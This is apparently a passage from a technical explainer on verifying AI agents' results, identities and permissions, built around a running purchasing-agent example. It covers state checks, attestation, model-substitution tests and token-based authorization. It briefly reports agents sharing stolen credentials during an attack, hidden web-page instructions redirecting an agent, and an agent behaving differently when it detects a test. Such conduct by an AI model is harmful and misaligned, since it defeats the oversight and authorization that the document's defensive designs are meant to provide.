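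The protected facts are easier to neglect because nobody asks for them explicitly. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate older desktop software, rejects a run if a monitored file or database row changes unexpectedly, even if the agent also made the intended change. A failed run typically still counts as valid if the monitored state is unchanged. This distinction is useful outside benchmarks too, because an agent that fails without changing anything can start again, but if it stops halfway, somebody first has to find what it changed.

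Such a test covers only the facts that its author listed, and it takes time. *Task-State Governance* compared its system with the same model operating the applications directly. The system met every applicable condition in 21 of 36 tasks, against 18 for the direct agent, but took about 2.2 times as long. Three extra tasks are weak evidence of an improvement, while the slowdown is clear enough. A company might reasonably reserve the full test for actions where a mistake would be serious.

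Reading records at different times can introduce errors. *Planarian* (2026), a system that saves and restores the state of an agent's environment, has to capture local files and remote services as they stood at one moment. Otherwise, the saved state can describe an environment that never existed. If the checker reads the supplier's orders at 10:00 and the account balance at 10:05, a payment in between can make two correct readings look inconsistent.

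A check can also change what it measures. For example, a trial order placed to test the account leaves an entry in the ledger. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) therefore instructs agents to run such checks on a copy where possible, and to recheck the final result after any check that could have changed it.

### Fields, hashes and fresh rebuilds

Once the checker has two readings, it can compare them field by field. This shows exactly what differs and lets the check's author ignore differences that don't matter. In a shopping task, Yin and colleagues require the right product and a quantity of one, but accept any value for the time the server added the item to the cart. The main work is deciding which fields matter, because the checker won't detect a change in a field that nobody thought to include.

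A *hash* is a short value computed from a whole file or record. If two copies have different hashes, their contents differ, and with a modern hash function an accidental match is unlikely enough to ignore. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) used hashes to test whether restored copies of an agent's environment were exact. The researchers made three kinds of small change to each of 15 saved states, such as adding one to a counter or dropping the last message, and comparing hashes detected all 45 changes.

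That result applies only to what the saved state contained. If the snapshot leaves out a background process, the hashes will match no matter what that process does. A hash also doesn't show which field changed or whether the change was harmless, and a single new timestamp is enough to change it. Hashes therefore suit protected facts, where any change is a reason to look closer. Checking required changes usually means comparing fields.

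A *fresh rebuild* tests whether the recorded instructions are enough to produce the result, which neither method can test. *HerAgent* (2026) applies it to agents that set up software environments. While repairing a setup, an agent may install a package by hand or set a temporary variable, and the setup then works on that machine because of changes that the saved script doesn't include. HerAgent runs the saved script again in a clean container, an isolated environment without those changes, and accepts the setup only if this second run also succeeds.

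Rebuilding suits work that a machine can repeat without consequences. It doesn't suit order 7731, because placing the order again could create a second purchase. The closest equivalent for a purchase is to rebuild the account's balance from the supplier's list of transactions and compare it with the balance in the agent's notes. That could reveal a missing order, but only if the list is complete.

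### StateAct's finish gate

All of these methods compare the record with something else, but the checker doesn't always have the correct value. *StateAct*, published by Salesforce researchers in July 2026, shows how much a check can do without the correct value. The researchers tested their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long jobs in desktop software.

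StateAct's finish gate, a separate checking agent, sees only the task and the machine, not the main agent's account of its work. The gate can run commands, open files and query web pages, but StateAct blocks its editing tools and doesn't give it the correct answers. If the gate finds a gap, it sends the main agent back to fix it, for up to three rounds.

One task was to import fourteen events into a calendar. The file in the downloads folder contained all fourteen, so an agent that checked there would have found nothing wrong. The gate checked the calendar application's own store, which held only eight events, and rejected the result. The gate is good at catching this kind of error, as well as missing files, unsaved edits and results saved in the wrong place.

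It was much worse at determining whether the saved values were right. Of the 105 tasks that reached the gate, the benchmark's grader scored 29 as fully successful and 76 as imperfect.

| Grader's judgement | Gate passed | Gate rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully successful | 28 | 1 | 29 |
| Imperfect | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Total | 96 | 9 | 105 |

Eight of the nine final rejections were correct, but only 28 of the 96 passes (29%) were. Of all the tasks that reached the gate, 28% had succeeded, so a pass was almost no evidence of success.

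The researchers examined the 79 imperfect tasks by hand, including three that never reached the gate. They attributed 38 to faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. Another 14 had faults that the gate should have caught, and 22 involved audio, video, real-time interaction or ambiguous instructions. They did not break down the remaining five.

The gate had to work out the correct values from the same documents as the main agent, so both could misread them in the same way. Hiding the agent's account prevents it from leading the gate to a wrong answer, but the gate can still reach that answer independently.

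Sometimes the documents did settle the matter. In a task with forty sales leads, the gate worked out every lead's status and found that the agent had taken one status from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email that superseded that record, and the corrected result passed.

That correction also shows why the table understates the gate's value, since a fault that the gate catches and the agent repairs counts as a pass. The gate sent the agent back on 28 tasks, and six of those ended in full success. When the researchers removed the gate, full successes fell from 26.9% to 23.1% of tasks, and the average score with partial credit fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. The first drop is about four tasks out of 108, which could easily be chance. Still, the gate needs no task-specific code, so even a modest gain takes little extra work.

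Missing values can also cause a verifier to reject correct work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write programs that verify other agents' work. One program had no usable expected state and rejected all nine correct cases. In another attempt, the agent wrote a successful verifier after performing the correct exchange in a live environment and saving the resulting state to compare against.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets better rules for its verifier, which must work out the expected answer from the specification without reusing the agent's method. If it can't run the decisive check, it must report the requirement as unverified and explain why. Under these rules, many of StateAct's 68 mistaken passes might have been marked undetermined, so a person would at least have known where to look.

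For order 7731, a checker can easily find the expected values outside the agent. The buyer's instruction gives the item and quantity, and the supplier's price list gives the price, $104.50 per filter. If the checker took these values from the agent's request instead, it would confirm the order even if the agent had asked for the wrong item.

### Which record should win

Some systems run a *reconciliation loop*, which repeats the comparison indefinitely and acts on every difference. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, does this with programs called controllers. If an operator declares that a web service should have three running copies and the controller finds only two, it starts a third. It keeps checking after the numbers match, so it also replaces any copy that crashes later.

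Each round starts from a new reading, so one missed message does little lasting harm. But the loop depends on the record showing the effects of the agent's recent actions. If the purchasing agent reads the ledger before order 7731 appears there, it will find no filters on order and buy another forty, and it may do the same in the next round.

Infrastructure teams also compare their live systems with files that describe how those systems should look. Tools such as Terraform use these files to create servers and networks. A difference between the live system and the files is called *configuration drift*. *RIVA* (2026), which uses language models to detect drift, describes how it arises. Because of a bug, a cloud provider may create a server with a missing setting and report no error. Later, an engineer may apply an urgent fix by hand, or automatic scaling may change the number of servers.

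These causes need opposite repairs. Suppose the file specifies four servers, and an engineer raises the number to eight during a surge in traffic. A loop that treats the file as correct will shut down four servers and may cause the outage the engineer had just prevented. But if a provider's bug created only three servers, the same loop would correctly add a fourth.

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) describes NSync, which repairs in the other direction. It reads the cloud provider's record of changes made outside the configuration files, then edits the files to match. NSync achieved an accuracy of 0.97 on 372 test cases from five Terraform projects. That figure measures how well it carries changes into the files, not whether anyone should have made them. If somebody accidentally opened a database to the internet, an accurate update would make that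 mistake part of the intended configuration.

So when the live system and the file disagree, neither is always right. The live system is authoritative about how many servers are running now, but the number that should be running is a decision, and the company has to settle in advance who may make it. For example, it could let automatic scaling set the number of servers within limits, and accept changes to network access only through reviewed edits to the file. When the loop finds a difference, it should then look up who made the change before reversing anything.

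The same rule applies to purchases. Suppose the agent's notes show forty filters on order and the ledger shows thirty. The agent should correct its notes straight away, because the ledger is the authority on how many filters are on order. Whether to order ten more is a separate question, because the supplier may have made a mistake or the buyer may have phoned that morning to reduce the order. In the second case, ordering ten more would undo a legitimate decision and spend $1,045 that the buyer had chosen to save. *Task-State Governance* handles such cases by showing the outside change to the user as a conflict and leaving the choice to them.

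### How many alarms are real

Before letting software act on mismatches, a company needs to know how many of its alarms will be genuine. Let π be the share of tasks that really failed, *d* the share of failures that the check detects and *f* the share of sound tasks that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Take a check that detects 95% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound tasks, and suppose that 1% of tasks fail. In 10,000 tasks, the expected results are:

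| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound task | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32%, are real. The check is quite good, but sound tasks outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces more alarms than the failures do. If 20% of tasks failed, about 92% of the alarms from the same check would be real.

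Eight of the nine rejections in StateAct were correct, partly because 76 of the 105 tasks that reached the gate had imperfect results. The gate caught 8 of those 76 and wrongly rejected 1 of the 29 good results. At those rates, if only 1% of results were imperfect, about 3% of its rejections would be correct. That estimate is very imprecise because it rests on a single false rejection, but it shows that a gate's record on hard benchmark tasks is a poor guide to how far its rejections could be trusted in routine work.

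False alarms do little harm if a person spends a minute checking each one, but a lot if software automatically resubmits every order that appears to be missing. At the rates in the table, the software would correctly resubmit 95 failed orders and duplicate 198 good ones.

Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more here than catching the last few failures. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 32% to about 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 83%. A second check with the same error rates, run only on the alarms, would do even better if its errors were independent of the first. About 90 real failures and 4 false alarms would remain, so roughly 96% of the confirmed alarms would be real, but the second check would miss five more failures. How much a second check helps depends on why the first alarm was false. If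 the ledger hadn't been updated yet, reading it again a second later will probably give the same wrong answer, but a call to the supplier's order desk might not.

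## Verifying which system is running

The supplier's ledger can show that order 7731 exists, but not which program placed it. Another program may have used the purchasing agent's login, or somebody may have changed the agent's model before it placed the order. The buyer's company needs to know which registered agent it is dealing with, what code and model that agent runs, and whether the agent is working properly now. Confirming one of these facts does not confirm the others, because an agent keeps its registered name when its model changes, and an agent with the right model may have lost its connection to the supplier.

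An agent's own statement is not enough to verify which system is running or whether it is ready to work. Any program can send the words "purchasing agent, version 3". A language model answers questions about its name from its training data and its prompt, so one extra line in the prompt can make a substitute give the expected answer. An agent that has lost half of a conversation may still report that it is ready, because nothing in the remaining half reveals the loss.

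A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows that companies have few ways to verify each other's AI agents. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from buying on its site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in their web requests, and Muse doesn't send one. Even if Muse sent the text, it would be weak evidence of identity, since a dishonest agent could leave it out or copy another agent's.

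### Names, keys and shared logins

The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's login. But if the purchasing agent uses the buyer's login, the supplier's log will name the buyer no matter which of them placed order 7731. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes sharing logins this way as common and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable, which matters most in fields such as payments and health records.

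A shared service account causes the same problem. In an example from Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard, and the assistant grants it through an administrator's account. The log shows the administrator's account but not the employee who asked.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes giving every agent its own identity in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026). When an agent performs a task for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard, can record both identities. The supplier's log would then show that the purchasing agent placed the order on the buyer's behalf.

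A separate identity helps only if other programs can't use it. API keys and ordinary access tokens are *bearer credentials*, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A server receiving one of those credentials could not identify the user from the credential alone.

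A stolen credential with a short lifetime soon expires, and binding it to a cryptographic key also limits who can use it before then. In one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent creates a pair of keys and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The agent then signs each request with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. However, someone who controls the agent's machine can still send validly signed requests, as can the agent itself if a malicious document has misled it.

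Thakker points out ways to lose these benefits by accident. If a long-lived refresh token is stored beside the short-lived one, a thief can use the refresh token to keep getting new tokens. If a proxy adds one shared credential to every agent's requests, all the agents look the same in the logs.

The agent still needs a first credential, and pasting a password into its settings would recreate the original problem. *Workload identity* avoids this by identifying running software from facts about where and how it runs. The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). An administrator registers the properties that identify the purchasing agent, such as its machine, its operating-system account and its container image. When the agent asks for a credential, a separate program on the machine reads these properties from the operating system. If they match the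 registered ones, the issuer signs a short-lived document that links the agent's registered name to a key.

How much that document proves depends on which properties the administrator registers. If the administrator registers only the operating-system account, any program running under that account can obtain the agent's name. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends instead that the identity depend on claims such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and that the receiving system validate those claims at every critical operation.

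NIST is still working out what a complete arrangement should look like. In February 2026, it asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said standards are normally much more mature when such work begins.

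The paper drew more than 600 responses. That October, Booth and three colleagues set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.

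NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so for now the tenets are closer to design goals than to a test a product could pass. Consumer agents are one of the harder cases. NIST explained in August that a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may mistake it for the customer if the two share a password. Amazon has much the same problem with Muse.

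### Remote attestation

A credential identifies the holder of a key, while *remote attestation* gives a distant party signed evidence of what software a machine has loaded. RFC 9334, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force architecture, divides the work among three main roles. The *attester* is the machine that produces the evidence, the *verifier* appraises it, and the *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to proceed.

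RFC 9334 splits the attester into two parts so that the software being checked doesn't have to be trusted to report on itself. One part contains the software to be measured, and the other measures it and signs the results. Protected hardware keeps the measured software from changing the measurements or using the signing key.

Suppose the purchasing agent and its model run on the company's own server, which has a security chip. A check would go as follows.

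1. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each component before running it, and the chip adds that hash to a register. If *r* is the register's old value, *c* the component and *H* the hash function, the new value is *r*′ = *H*(*r* ‖ *H*(*c*)), where ‖ means joining two values end to end.
2. The verifier sends the server a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, which proves that the evidence is recent (see "When the source is out of date").
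3. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes of approved components.
4. The relying party, in this case the company's gateway to the supplier, reads the verifier's result and lets the order through or refuses it.

With this formula, software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. A tampered component therefore can't erase its own hash, which the server recorded before the component ran. This relies on the chip and on the small piece of code that takes the first measurement, because nothing earlier has measured that code.

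RFC 9334 describes two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the attester obtains a signed result from the verifier and shows it to each relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model suits an agent that deals with many suppliers, since the verifier doesn't have to answer each one. However, the result can become outdated while the agent holds it.

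Either way, the supplier must trust the verifier but doesn't need to know the correct hashes for every customer's software. If the buyer's company runs the verifier and chooses the reference values, the supplier learns only that the agent is running what the company approved.

### When the agent changes after enrolment

Suppose the company enrolled version 3 of the purchasing agent with a prompt that restricted it to approved suppliers. An engineer later deletes that restriction to clear a backlog and restarts the agent. The agent keeps its name and key, so the credential check passes. The ledger check also passes, because the agent places the orders it reports. But if the server hashes the prompt file at startup, the new hash won't match the reference value, and the gateway can refuse the next order.

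Whether attestation detects a change depends on where the changed part is stored and when the server measures it.

| Change after enrolment | Credential check | Attestation of the company's server | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer edits the prompt file and restarts the agent | Passes | Hash differs | Attestation |
| Engineer edits a prompt that the agent reads from a database while running | Passes | No difference | Hashing the prompt each time the agent loads it |
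| Engineer replaces the model file on the server and restarts the agent | Passes | Hash differs | Attestation |
| Outside vendor replaces the model behind an unchanged name | Passes | No difference | Attestation by the vendor, or tests of the model's answers |

In the two cases with no difference, a careless verifier would report a match for the whole agent, but the correct verdict on the prompt or the model is "undetermined" because the measurements don't cover it. Many companies rent their models from vendors, so attesting only their own server would often leave out the model, which matters most.

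The company also has to keep the reference values up to date. If it approves version 4 but forgets to add the new hashes, the gateway will reject a legitimate agent. If this happens at every update, the staff may start to accept any value. Forgetting to remove old hashes is harder to notice. If version 2 had a fault that caused duplicate orders and its hashes are still on the list, a server running version 2 will pass. The company has to keep its register of agents up to date too. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term *identity drift* for cases where an agent's capabilities change but its trust and authorization levels don't. The section "When the source is wrong, unreachable or not independent" covers conflicts between registries.

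Agents with long-term memory change without any new release. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) examines how to decide whether such a change was legitimate. It proves that a test of the resulting state alone can't distinguish an authorized change from an unauthorized one that ends in the same state. Its verifier therefore also requires evidence of who authorized each change and what information supported it.

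In He and Yu's tests on synthetic examples, a check of textual similarity accepted 60% of the invalid changes, while their verifier classified all 576 held-out cases correctly. They generated those cases from the same kinds of rule that the verifier applies, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its specification but doesn't show how it would perform in a company. Their method also doesn't cover the model's weights or authenticate a running agent, so it would have to work alongside attestation.

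Even complete and current measurements show only what the server loaded. If a supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to change the delivery address, the agent may follow them while every measured file stays the same. A model that makes bad choices will also match its reference value if the company approved that model. Attestation still lets the company connect its earlier tests to the agent now running. If version 3 handled a month of trial orders well, a match shows that the same version is placing today's orders, though these may be harder.

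### Testing a rented model through its answers

When a vendor runs the model and offers no attestation, a customer can only examine what the model returns. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the customer needs to compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the advertised model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical comparison of two samples. Let *k* measure the similarity of two answers, let *X* and *X*′ be answers from the service, and let *Y* and *Y*′ be answers from the trusted copy. Their test estimates

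*D*² = E[*k*(*X*, *X*′)] + E[*k*(*Y*, *Y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*X*, *Y*)],

where E means the average over many answers. If both sets come from the same model under the same settings, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and *D*² is zero. A clearly positive estimate suggests that something differs.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried, so it missed a typical alteration more than a fifth of the time. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 returned answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. If the test wrongly flags 5% of faithful services, chance would account for only one or two of the 11.

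A difference doesn't prove fraud. The vendor may have stored the weights at lower precision to save money or added a watermark, and either can change the answers. The survey is also more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about any particular vendor today. If only 5% of services had altered their model, about 45% of the alarms from a test with a 77.4% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would be correct. A customer should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

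Vendors can also make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text were weak against subtle changes and against vendors that substituted another model at random. If a vendor sends a share *s* of requests to a cheaper model, *D* shrinks to *s* times its full value, and the number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/*s*². Detecting substitution in a tenth of requests would take about a hundred times as many answers as detecting it in all of them. A vendor that recognises the test prompts could avoid detection by sending them to the real model.

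Customers of a closed model usually have no trusted copy of it. They can save answers from the day they approved the service and compare new answers with those. This may reveal a later change, but it can't show that the vendor was running the advertised model at the time of approval.

*AgentDID* instead relies on a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. Before issuing a credential, the issuer sends the agent a new prompt and checks the reply for the claimed model's watermark, using a detector that anyone can run. But an impostor could forward the prompt to the real model and return its answer. The issuer also runs the test only when issuing a credential, so a later change of model would go unnoticed until the next credential is issued. The design's security proof assumes that the watermark is secure and the issuer honest, and the experimental results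 do not include the watermark test's error rate.

### Whether the agent is working now

In AgentDID, one agent checks another's credentials and then gives it a small task called a *readiness probe*. In the published example, the second agent must summarise a text, get the current date with one tool and compute a hash of the text with another, all before a deadline. The first agent supplies new text each time, so an old reply won't pass. It checks that the hash matches exactly and uses a language model to judge whether the second agent's reply agrees with what the tools returned.

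A second task tests whether the agent still has the conversation so far. Both sides put their record of it into a standard format, compute a hash and compare the results. If a restart has erased messages from the agent's copy, the hashes will differ.

The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, both for one pair of agents and for fifty pairs running it at once. The identity check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for a blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long. That delay is reasonable before a $4,180 order but would be tiresome before every message.

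AgentDID's experiments measured speed and cost, and did not include attacks. A correct reply shows that something with access to the agent's key completed the task in time, but not that the enrolled model did the work, since a substitute could call the same tools or pass the task to another system. The proof rules out false readiness largely by defining readiness as behaviour the checking agent can observe. That definition is sensible for checking whether a service responds, but it provides no evidence about what produced the response.

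Similarly, matching conversation hashes don't show that the model received the full conversation. The harness may store the full conversation but give the model a shortened version to save space. The hashes will still match, even if the shortened version leaves out the buyer's instruction to order forty filters.

The probe also has to resemble the work the agent does. Hashing a paragraph shows little about whether a purchasing agent can deal with the supplier. The company could ask the agent for the current price of a pump filter and compare the reply with its own reading of the supplier's price list. If both prices are $104.50, the agent could probably reach the list and read it correctly a few seconds ago, unless it repeated a saved price. Testing the ordering step in the same way would require buying something.

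## Verifying that permission still holds

Even the right agent running the right model may no longer have the buyer's permission to order forty pump filters. The buyer is the authoritative source on this, but phoning the buyer before every request is impractical, so most systems store the buyer's decision and check the stored copy.

### A token is a stored decision

When the buyer lets the agent spend up to $5,000 per order, an authorization server records the decision and issues an *access token*. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the receiving system accepts it instead of asking the buyer again. The token is therefore evidence of the buyer's decision at the time the server issued it. Its expiry time limits how long anyone can rely on that decision, but the server sets that time without knowing when the buyer will change their mind.

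A *self-contained token* holds the decision itself, including the agent's name, the spending limit and the expiry time, and is signed by the issuer. The receiving system can check the signature and the time without contacting anyone, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But if the buyer withdraws permission, the token doesn't change and its signature is still valid.

Other tokens are random strings with no meaning of their own. The receiving system sends the string to the issuer, which looks up its current record and replies. This can reveal a withdrawal as soon as the issuer has recorded it, but it adds a network request to every order and fails when the issuer is unavailable.

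A common compromise is to store the issuer's answer for a short time. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would allow a stored answer to be used only up to a set age. After that, the enforcement point must get a current answer or refuse the action. The section "When the source is out of date" covers how long a withdrawal of permission can go unnoticed while a stored answer is in use.

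Suppose the server issues a token at 9:00 that expires at 17:00, and the agent places order 7731 at 10:00. The table shows what would happen to another order that afternoon under each kind of token.

| What has happened by then | Self-contained token | Token looked up at the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has withdrawn permission at the issuer | Accepted | Refused |
| The buyer has lowered the limit to $3,000 at the issuer | Accepted up to $5,000 | Accepted up to $3,000 |
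| The buyer has told a colleague to stop the orders, but nobody has told the issuer | Accepted | Accepted |
| The agent has finished the task | Accepted | Accepted, unless the issuer knows that the task is over |

The security organisation OWASP calls the problem in the second row *workflow authorization drift*. In its example, which Shajari cites, a procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent uses the old token to make the purchase anyway. OWASP recommends authorizing each action separately and limiting permissions to one task and a short time.

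The last row is easier to overlook because nobody has changed their mind. The agent has ordered the forty filters the buyer wanted, but its token works for another seven hours. If hidden instructions on a supplier's web page lead the agent to order more, the new order will pass as long as it costs less than $5,000. The company could prevent this by having the issuer revoke the token as soon as order 7731 appears in the supplier's ledger.

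### What has to match

A token may be current but not cover the request it comes with. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that each use of a tool needs its own decision. That decision should take into account the chain of people and programs behind the request, the operation, its target and details, the scope of the permission and the time. For the purchasing agent, the check consists of six comparisons.

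| What must match | Order 7731 | An order that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person who granted permission | The buyer, who controls the budget | A colleague without a budget approved it |
| The agent | The enrolled purchasing agent | Another agent presents a copied token |
| The exact effect | Forty of this filter, sent to the company's warehouse | The same filters, sent to another address |
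| The limit | $4,180, against a limit of $5,000 | Fifty filters for $5,225 |
| The purpose | Replacing worn filters in the company's pumps | Filters for an employee's private business |
| The time | During the task, before the token expires | A repeat order after the task has ended |

The exact effect is the easiest of these to check mechanically. In Shajari's design, the authorization server puts the important details of an action into a standard format and hashes them. The enforcement point hashes the action it is about to let through and refuses it if the hashes differ. An agent that got permission to send the filters to the warehouse couldn't then change the address. Shajari's prototype does not include this mechanism, but other designs take a similar approach. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized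 description of an operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and performs only the operation that matches the description.

Checking the limit may require a record of earlier orders. Two orders of $4,180 are each within a limit of $5,000 per order, although together they cost $8,360. If the buyer meant $5,000 in total, the checker needs a running total of what every agent has spent from that budget. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

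Purpose is the hardest to check, because nothing in an order proves what the filters are for. The checker can require a job number and confirm that the job is open, but a misled agent can put a genuine job number on the wrong order. Some systems, such as Task Shield, test whether an action would help with the user's task. Zhou and Zhang point out that Task Shield's test measures relevance and does not grant permission. Overnight delivery might help with the task, but the buyer may not have agreed to pay for it.

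An agent may also be able to do something it isn't permitted to do. In Shajari's example, a broker offers an account plenty of credit, but the account's owner has forbidden the agent to borrow. Similarly, a $20,000 credit line from the supplier would not raise the purchasing agent's limit.

### Deciding and enforcing

The component that makes these comparisons, such as the policy engine Open Policy Agent, is often separate from the enforcement point, as in NIST's zero trust design. This lets a company keep its rules in one place and enforce them in many. However, a correct refusal has no effect if the enforcement point does not apply it or the agent can reach the supplier by another route.

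In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen model through 128 synthetic episodes with an enforcement point, a gate that checked each proposal against a trusted ledger, and 128 without one. The model attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight went through without the gate, and none did with it.

This result is closer to a demonstration than a measurement, because a gate with a correct ledger blocks unauthorized actions by design. The gate also didn't improve the model's own judgement. Choi and colleagues arranged the episodes in pairs with opposite correct answers, and the model didn't get both answers right for any pair, with or without the gate.

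The enforcement point's position also matters. If a gateway approves an order and then queues it, permission could change before the order takes effect (see "When facts change between the check and the action").

### When the reasons for a permission no longer apply

Sometimes a permission should shrink even though nobody has withdrawn it. Suppose the buyer set the $5,000 limit after the agent had handled a month of trial orders well, all with suppliers that charged fixed prices. One of those suppliers then starts changing its prices every hour. The trial results are still genuine and recent, but they are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the new prices.

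Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) makes permission depend on such evidence. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*(*t*)),

where *X*(*t*) is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. In the example, the trial results are valid but no longer applicable.

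ACCA derives the agent's permission from the evidence in four steps.

1. It selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable.
2. It works out which claims that evidence supports, such as that the agent can trade safely without supervision.
3. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims, which gives the permitted actions, the limits and the degree of supervision.
4. It keeps the result below a ceiling that the person granting permission has set.

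New evidence can therefore widen the agent's permission, but never beyond the ceiling.

Each state of the permission has a version number, which Shajari calls the *authority epoch*. The number rises by one whenever a reassessment changes the permission in any way, and otherwise stays the same. Every approved action carries the number under which ACCA approved it, and the enforcement point refuses the action if that number is no longer current.

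Shajari illustrates this with a trading agent. ACCA approves an order under version 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before a worker program sends it to the broker, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, which raises the version to 42. A worker that treated everything in the queue as approved would still send the order. An enforcement point that compares the two version numbers blocks it, and the order can proceed only if it passes a complete new authorization under version 42.

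Suppose the limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 while the queue holds two orders, one for $8,000 and one for $600. The enforcement point refuses both because both carry version 41. On reassessment, only the $600 order passes. Nobody has edited a rule or revoked a token, and a check of expiry times alone would have let both orders through.

The refusal of the $600 order shows how imprecise a single counter is. In the prototype, one number covers everything an agent may do for a given person, so changing one limit, even to raise it, invalidates all the agent's waiting actions for that person. These needless refusals err on the side of caution, but frequent changes would force the system to authorize the same orders repeatedly.

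The counter can also miss a withdrawal. If the buyer cancels the approval for order 7731 but leaves the $5,000 limit in place, the agent's overall permission stays the same, so the version doesn't change. ACCA has an optional second number for approvals of individual actions, but Shajari did not test it.

Shajari's tests used a single trading setting with a simulated broker. In place of the queue from the example, a test program sent the gateway an order approved under version 1 after the version had changed to 2. The gateway refused the order without contacting the broker.

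In another test, the market moved from conditions the agent had been evaluated in to unfamiliar ones. The evidence stayed valid but no longer applied, so the agent lost permission to trade with real money and its limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its permission under version 3. A change to the dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended.

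Shajari also gave two policies the same evidence after a change in conditions. One cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the other allowed live trading up to $5,000. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, since evidence alone apparently doesn't determine how much an agent may do.

These results show that the prototype follows its rules in the tested cases, but not that it would notice the right changes in a real market. It responds only to changes that it observes and that somebody has already linked to the evidence. Shajari also acknowledges that an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each. Its test results could then be valid and applicable but still make it look safer than it is.

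### Permission that passes through several hands

So far, the buyer has given permission to the agent directly. In larger organizations, permission often passes along a chain. The company may authorize a purchasing manager, who authorizes the agent, which may authorize a second agent to compare prices. The effect of withdrawing one of these grants can depend on which others exist.

Suppose two companies each allow a manager and an AI agent to place orders. In the first, the agent's permission comes only from the manager. In the second, the company has also authorized the agent directly. Each manager then leaves, and her company withdraws her permission to order. The first agent must stop ordering, but the second may continue because the company's direct authorization still holds.

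The day before she left, both companies would have had the same list of who may place orders. Choi and colleagues use a similar example to show that such a list is not enough to decide what should happen after a revocation. The system must also track which grants depend on which others.

They prove that the number of different situations behind one such list can be enormous. Suppose ten people and agents form a chain, with the company authorizing the first, the first authorizing the second, and so on. Everyone in the chain already has permission, so an extra grant from an earlier member to a later one doesn't change who may act today. Counting grants from the company itself, there are 45 possible extra grants, which gives 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations. Each extra grant can matter later, because if the recipient's other grants disappear, the recipient may still act only if the extra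 grant exists.

This information is easy to store, since 45 yes-or-no answers fit in six bytes. But a language model that condenses its own history to save space might well drop it, because it has no effect on what anyone may do now.
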